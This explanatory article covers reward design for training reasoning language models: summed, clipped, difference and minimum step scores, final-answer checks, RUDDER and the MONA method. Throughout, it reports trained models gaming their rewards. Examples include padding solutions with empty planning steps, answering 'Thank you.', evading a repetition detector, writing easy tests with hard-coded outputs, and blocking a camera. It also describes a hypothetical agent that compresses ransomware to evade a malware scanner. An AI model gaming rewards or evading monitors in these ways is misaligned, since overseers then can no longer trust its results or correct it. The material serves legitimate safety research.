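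Gao and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, on mathematics questions with this summed reward. When they asked it for the tenth term of a sequence, it wrote steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Establish formula", which scored above 0.9 without containing any mathematics. Later steps, each a single word or an emoji, scored only 0.1 to 0.2 but still added to the total reward, which reached 146.42.

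Simple adjustments for length don't reliably solve this. With a fixed penalty of 0.5 per step, a redundant step that scores 0.8 still adds 0.3 to the total. Averaging the scores removes the reward for length alone, but a redundant step that scores above the average still raises it. Gao and colleagues tested both adjustments on solutions they had padded themselves, and found that under each one, some kinds of padding could still score higher than the original solution.

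### Clipping the scores or taking differences

Their first remedy, Clip, sets a threshold η and counts only the amount by which a score falls short of it:

clipped reward = min(step score − η, 0)

With η = 0.9, a step that scores 0.95 earns 0 and one that scores 0.3 loses 0.6. Ten redundant steps at 0.8 now subtract 1 instead of adding 8. No step can earn a positive reward, so the model can improve its total only by avoiding low-scoring steps and finding the right answer.

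The second remedy, Delta, subtracts the next step's score:

difference reward = this step's score − next step's score

The last step gets no step reward, and the step before it gets its full score as its reward. If the first three steps of a four-step solution score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8, the step rewards are 0.2, −0.1, 0.8 and 0. Training credits each step with the sum of its own reward and all later ones: 0.9 for the first step, 0.7 for the second and 0.8 for the third. Each step before the last therefore gets credit for its own score and for the final answer, however many steps follow.

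Delta subtracts the next step's score from the current one, whereas a scheme based on changes would reward a rise in score from one step to the next. Every score but the first cancels in the solution's total, so the model can't accumulate reward by adding steps. It may still prefer a needless step that scores 0.95 to a useful one that scores 0.7.

The table gives the small model's accuracy on the MATH benchmark when it always chose the most probable next word. The result for summed scores comes from the first of five passes through the training questions, because performance got worse after that. The other trained models completed all five.

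| Reward during training | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| No further training | 24.90% |
| Final answer only | 30.58% |
| Final answer and summed step scores | 11.16% |
| Final answer and clipped scores | 30.30% |
| Final answer and difference rewards | 30.68% |
| Final answer, clipping and differences | 31.44% |

The remedies prevented the collapse but improved little on final-answer checks alone. Across six models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, adding both remedies changed accuracy by between −0.42 and +0.86 percentage points. MATH has 5,000 test questions, so an accuracy near 30% has a standard error of about 0.65 points, and no single difference of this size is convincing. But five of the six models improved, and all six improved by 0.41 to 1.84 points when their answers were sampled with some randomness, so a small benefit is likely.

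### Scoring a solution by its worst step

One false step can ruin a proof, however many good steps surround it. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, therefore replace the sum of the step scores with their minimum:

score of a solution = min(r₁, r₂, …, rₙ)

If four steps score 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.9, their sum is 2.9 and their minimum is 0.3. Adding ten redundant steps that each score 0.8 raises the sum to 10.9 but leaves the minimum unchanged. With the minimum, the worst step and all the steps before it each get a credit of 0.3, and the steps after it get none.

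In practice, Cheng and colleagues use a smooth approximation. They multiply each score r by a weight proportional to exp(−r/T), where T = 0.1 and the weights add up to 1, then sum the results. The lowest score gets nearly all the weight. In the example, ten redundant steps would still raise this total, but only by about 0.03.

One process reward model was trained on human judgements of individual reasoning steps. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on the sum of that model's scores, the run collapsed at training step 25. Reasoning steps that planned a solution scored higher than those that attempted one, so Qwen learned to plan without solving anything. By training step 80, its average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks had fallen from 39.5% to about 30%.

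With the minimum, the same model reached 49.3% using step scores alone, compared with 48.3% using final-answer checks alone. Combining the two did best, at 53.3%, although only a tenth of the training problems had answers to check. About 4.5 points of the 5-point lead over final-answer checks came from one test of 40 problems, where the combination scored 82.5% and final-answer checks scored 60%. The combination also beat final-answer checks on the other two models, by 3.8 and 2.7 points. All these figures come from the best version saved during each run, so they do not reflect later failures.

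In one such failure, at step 270 of the run that used only step scores, the model began to answer problems with "Thank you." or with nothing. The process reward model reads from left to right, so it gave these openings high scores even though no solution followed. Cheng and colleagues observed this kind of gaming in all their experiments without final-answer checks. The few checks in the combined version kept training stable.

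### Why DeepSeek-R1 relied on final answers

The Chinese company DeepSeek relied mainly on final-answer checks to train its reasoning model R1. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the first version, R1-Zero, received rewards from fixed rules that checked whether its answer matched the known one or its code worked, and whether it followed the required format.

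According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), DeepSeek had also tried process reward models but abandoned them, partly because it is hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. DeepSeek also concluded that using a model to score steps "inevitably leads to reward hacking" and requires extra work to retrain the scorer. Cheng and colleagues' experiments support this conclusion when step scores are used alone, but not when they are combined with final-answer checks.

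A final-answer check does not measure whether the reasoning is readable. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's report on the model, acknowledges that R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. A reward for keeping to one language made the text more readable but slightly reduced performance. In a later stage, DeepSeek added learned models of human preferences for tasks beyond reasoning, since many of those tasks have no single answer to check.

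When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores in their combined method, the model began to produce long, repetitive solutions that still ended in the right answer. The answer checker accepted them, and training collapsed within five steps. Using a detector to mark repetitive solutions as wrong helped little, because the model learned to repeat itself in ways the detector missed.

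Final-answer checks may also encourage guessing. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) suggests that a model can find an answer by trial and error, verify that it fits and get the same reward as a model that derived it. A wrong guess scores no lower than giving up, so guessing is always worth trying. The paper offers this as a conjecture and proposes a controlled training experiment to test it. If the conjecture is right, designers who care how a model reaches its answer need to score the method as well as the answer.

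### The price of a single reward at the end

When a model rarely solves a problem, final-answer checks give it almost no information about how to improve. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the model wrote eight solutions to each problem, and training compared each solution's reward with the average of the other seven. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time fails all eight attempts about 92% of the time. All eight solutions then get a reward of 0, so the model learns nothing from them. Step scores can still distinguish a solution that went wrong in its last line from one that went wrong in its first.

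Even when the final answer is correct, a final-answer score reinforces useful steps and detours alike, which is the credit assignment problem. Cheng and colleagues found that training with step scores reached the same accuracy as training with final-answer scores in about 30% as many training steps. This comparison excludes the work of producing the step scores. Gao and colleagues' method, for example, requires 80 continuations to label a ten-step solution.

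RUDDER, a method that Jose Arjona-Medina and colleagues published in 2019, spreads the final reward over the earlier steps without changing the total. It trains a network on finished episodes to predict the total reward from the steps so far. Each step's reward is the change in that prediction, and a correction at the end makes up any difference from the actual total.

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, and each step earns the change in the predicted reward, starting from zero. If the prediction is 0.8 after the first step and 0.2 after the second, and the answer after the third is wrong, the three steps earn +0.8, −0.6 and −0.2, which add up to 0. Ten redundant steps that left the prediction at 0.8 would have earned nothing. The predictions cancel in the total, just as marks do when the final potential is zero.

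Arjona-Medina and colleagues proved that redistributing the reward in this way leaves the best policy unchanged. They tested RUDDER on artificial tasks and Atari games, not on language models. A poor prediction can still assign credit to the wrong step and slow learning. The method also needs successful episodes to learn from, so it can't help with a problem the model never solves.

### Newer combinations

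*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) treats summing step scores as a known fault and cites Cheng and colleagues' use of the minimum step score as a remedy, but warns that accurate step scores require expert knowledge and careful labelling. A model can also learn to imitate rigorous reasoning by inserting logical-sounding transitions without doing the work. Neither taking the minimum nor taking a difference reveals this if the steps score well.

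*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) scores each step by the logarithm of the estimated probability that it is correct. This score is never positive, so extra steps can't raise the total. Ten redundant steps, each with an estimated probability of 0.8, would lower it by about 2.2. But this scoring also favours writing as little as possible, since an empty solution loses nothing. The reward for a correct final answer has to be large enough to outweigh that incentive.

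*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) lets the final answer override the step score. In its example, the right answer, 117, earns 1 regardless of the step score. An answer of 118, a known near miss, earns 0.6, and any other answer earns the step score. The model loses 0.3 if it repeats itself without reaching the right answer and 0.5 if it leaves out the required answer format, but its reward can't fall below 0. Padding the steps therefore can't raise the reward for a correct answer. The designer still has to anticipate the near misses, and a solution already reduced to 0 for repetition gets no further penalty for bad formatting.

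The results so far support combining bounded step scores with at least some final-answer checks. But Gao's and Cheng's experiments cover mathematics problems with exact answers and models of up to 7 billion parameters, so they don't show what works best for much larger models or longer tasks. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) notes that researchers have studied the weaknesses of process reward models much less than those of models that score whole answers.

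### The case against rewarding outcomes

The model in these mathematics experiments could not change the correct answer, but in many other tasks an agent can influence how others will judge its result. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) argue in *MONA* that rewarding final outcomes is dangerous in such tasks because it teaches agents to prepare exploits over several steps.

They give the example of an agent trained to make a profit with a computer, which discovers that it can send ransomware by email. Its developer scans outgoing code for malware and trains the agent not to set off the scanner. An agent rewarded for its eventual profit could then learn to compress the malicious code so that the scanner misses it, and the developer would see a profitable agent with no malware detections.

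MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) trains each action only on the reward for that action, which is equivalent to setting the discount factor to 0. That reward includes an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still carry out long plans, but it learns them from the overseer's approval of each step. The agent gains nothing from an early step that only makes a later reward easier to obtain.

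The approval must not depend on what the action led to, or the agent would again gain from shaping the outcome. This excludes step scores like those Gao and colleagues derived from whether continuations reached the right answer. It also means a later result can't correct a mistaken approval. If the overseer approved every rise in marked wealth, a trading agent would keep its reward for a paper gain even after the gain disappeared. MONA therefore needs an overseer who can judge whether a purchase is sensible, which is much harder than looking up a price.

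### Tests that were too easy

In Farquhar and colleagues' coding experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another language model judged whether the tests were valid and correct, but its instructions did not mention how much of the problem the tests covered. Gemini could therefore influence its own final score by writing easy tests that all had the same answer, then code that always returned that answer.

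The reward for the tests had a tenth the weight of the reward for the code. The code earned the fraction of tests it passed, minus 0.002 for each character. The table applies these rewards to two invented cases. In the first, the tests are thorough, with a quality score of 1, and the code that follows passes 80% of them in 200 characters. In the second, the tests are easy, with a quality score of 0.8, and the code passes all of them in 100 characters. The table leaves out a small reward, the same in both cases, for writing the right number of tests.

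| Part of the reward | Thorough tests | Easy tests |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the tests, after weighting | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Tests passed | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Charge for length | −0.40 | −0.20 |
| Credit for writing the tests, ordinary training | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Credit for writing the tests, MONA | 0.10 | 0.08 |

Ordinary training favours easy tests because they lead to a higher reward for the code. MONA ignores that later reward, so it favours thorough tests. Consistent with this, over ten runs of each method, models trained in the ordinary way earned more reward during training than the MONA models but wrote worse code, as measured by a separate set of high-quality tests.

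The result depends on the judge's slight preference for thorough tests. If both sets had scored 0.10 for quality, MONA would have given the model no reason to prefer either. Filan (2025) raised this objection in an interview with David Lindner, who co-wrote the paper. Lindner replied that the judge was told to check correctness but probably also favoured more comprehensive tests, as a human overseer would. The researchers had not run a version that rewarded correctness alone.

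The model also sometimes wrote code that listed the expected output for each test input. This exploit takes only one step, so MONA doesn't prevent it, and the researchers relied on the length penalty to discourage it. The starting conditions were also artificial, because Gemini was already good at such problems and the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. They acknowledge that this may have affected what it learned.

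### What MONA costs in performance

An agent trained with MONA can't learn a strategy whose value the overseer fails to recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the Go program AlphaGo's second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Expert players thought the move was a mistake until they saw how well it worked. An overseer scoring each move would probably have discouraged it.

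The loss in performance depends on the overseer's foresight. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the true future reward under the best policy, MONA finds a best policy. If the approval equals the future reward an expert would obtain, the agent does at least as well as the expert. Both results assume the overseer can calculate those values and that training finds the highest-scoring action.

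*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tests a weaker overseer in a small simulated world from the original MONA paper. The agent should push one box into a hole, but it can block a camera and push in two boxes to score twice. In the original data, ordinary training led to this exploit in 91.5% of cases. MONA with a perfect overseer led to no exploits, and the agent did the intended task 99.9% of the time. The best version with a learned overseer also led to no exploits, but the agent did the intended task only 11.9% of the time.

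This figure probably overstates the harm done by an imperfect overseer. Heath's run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and he attributes the failures to insufficient training. A run this short also can't show whether the exploit would have returned later. Farquhar and colleagues proposed MONA for more capable agents, whose exploits people might no longer be able to detect. They did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, and advised developers to improve their monitoring first.
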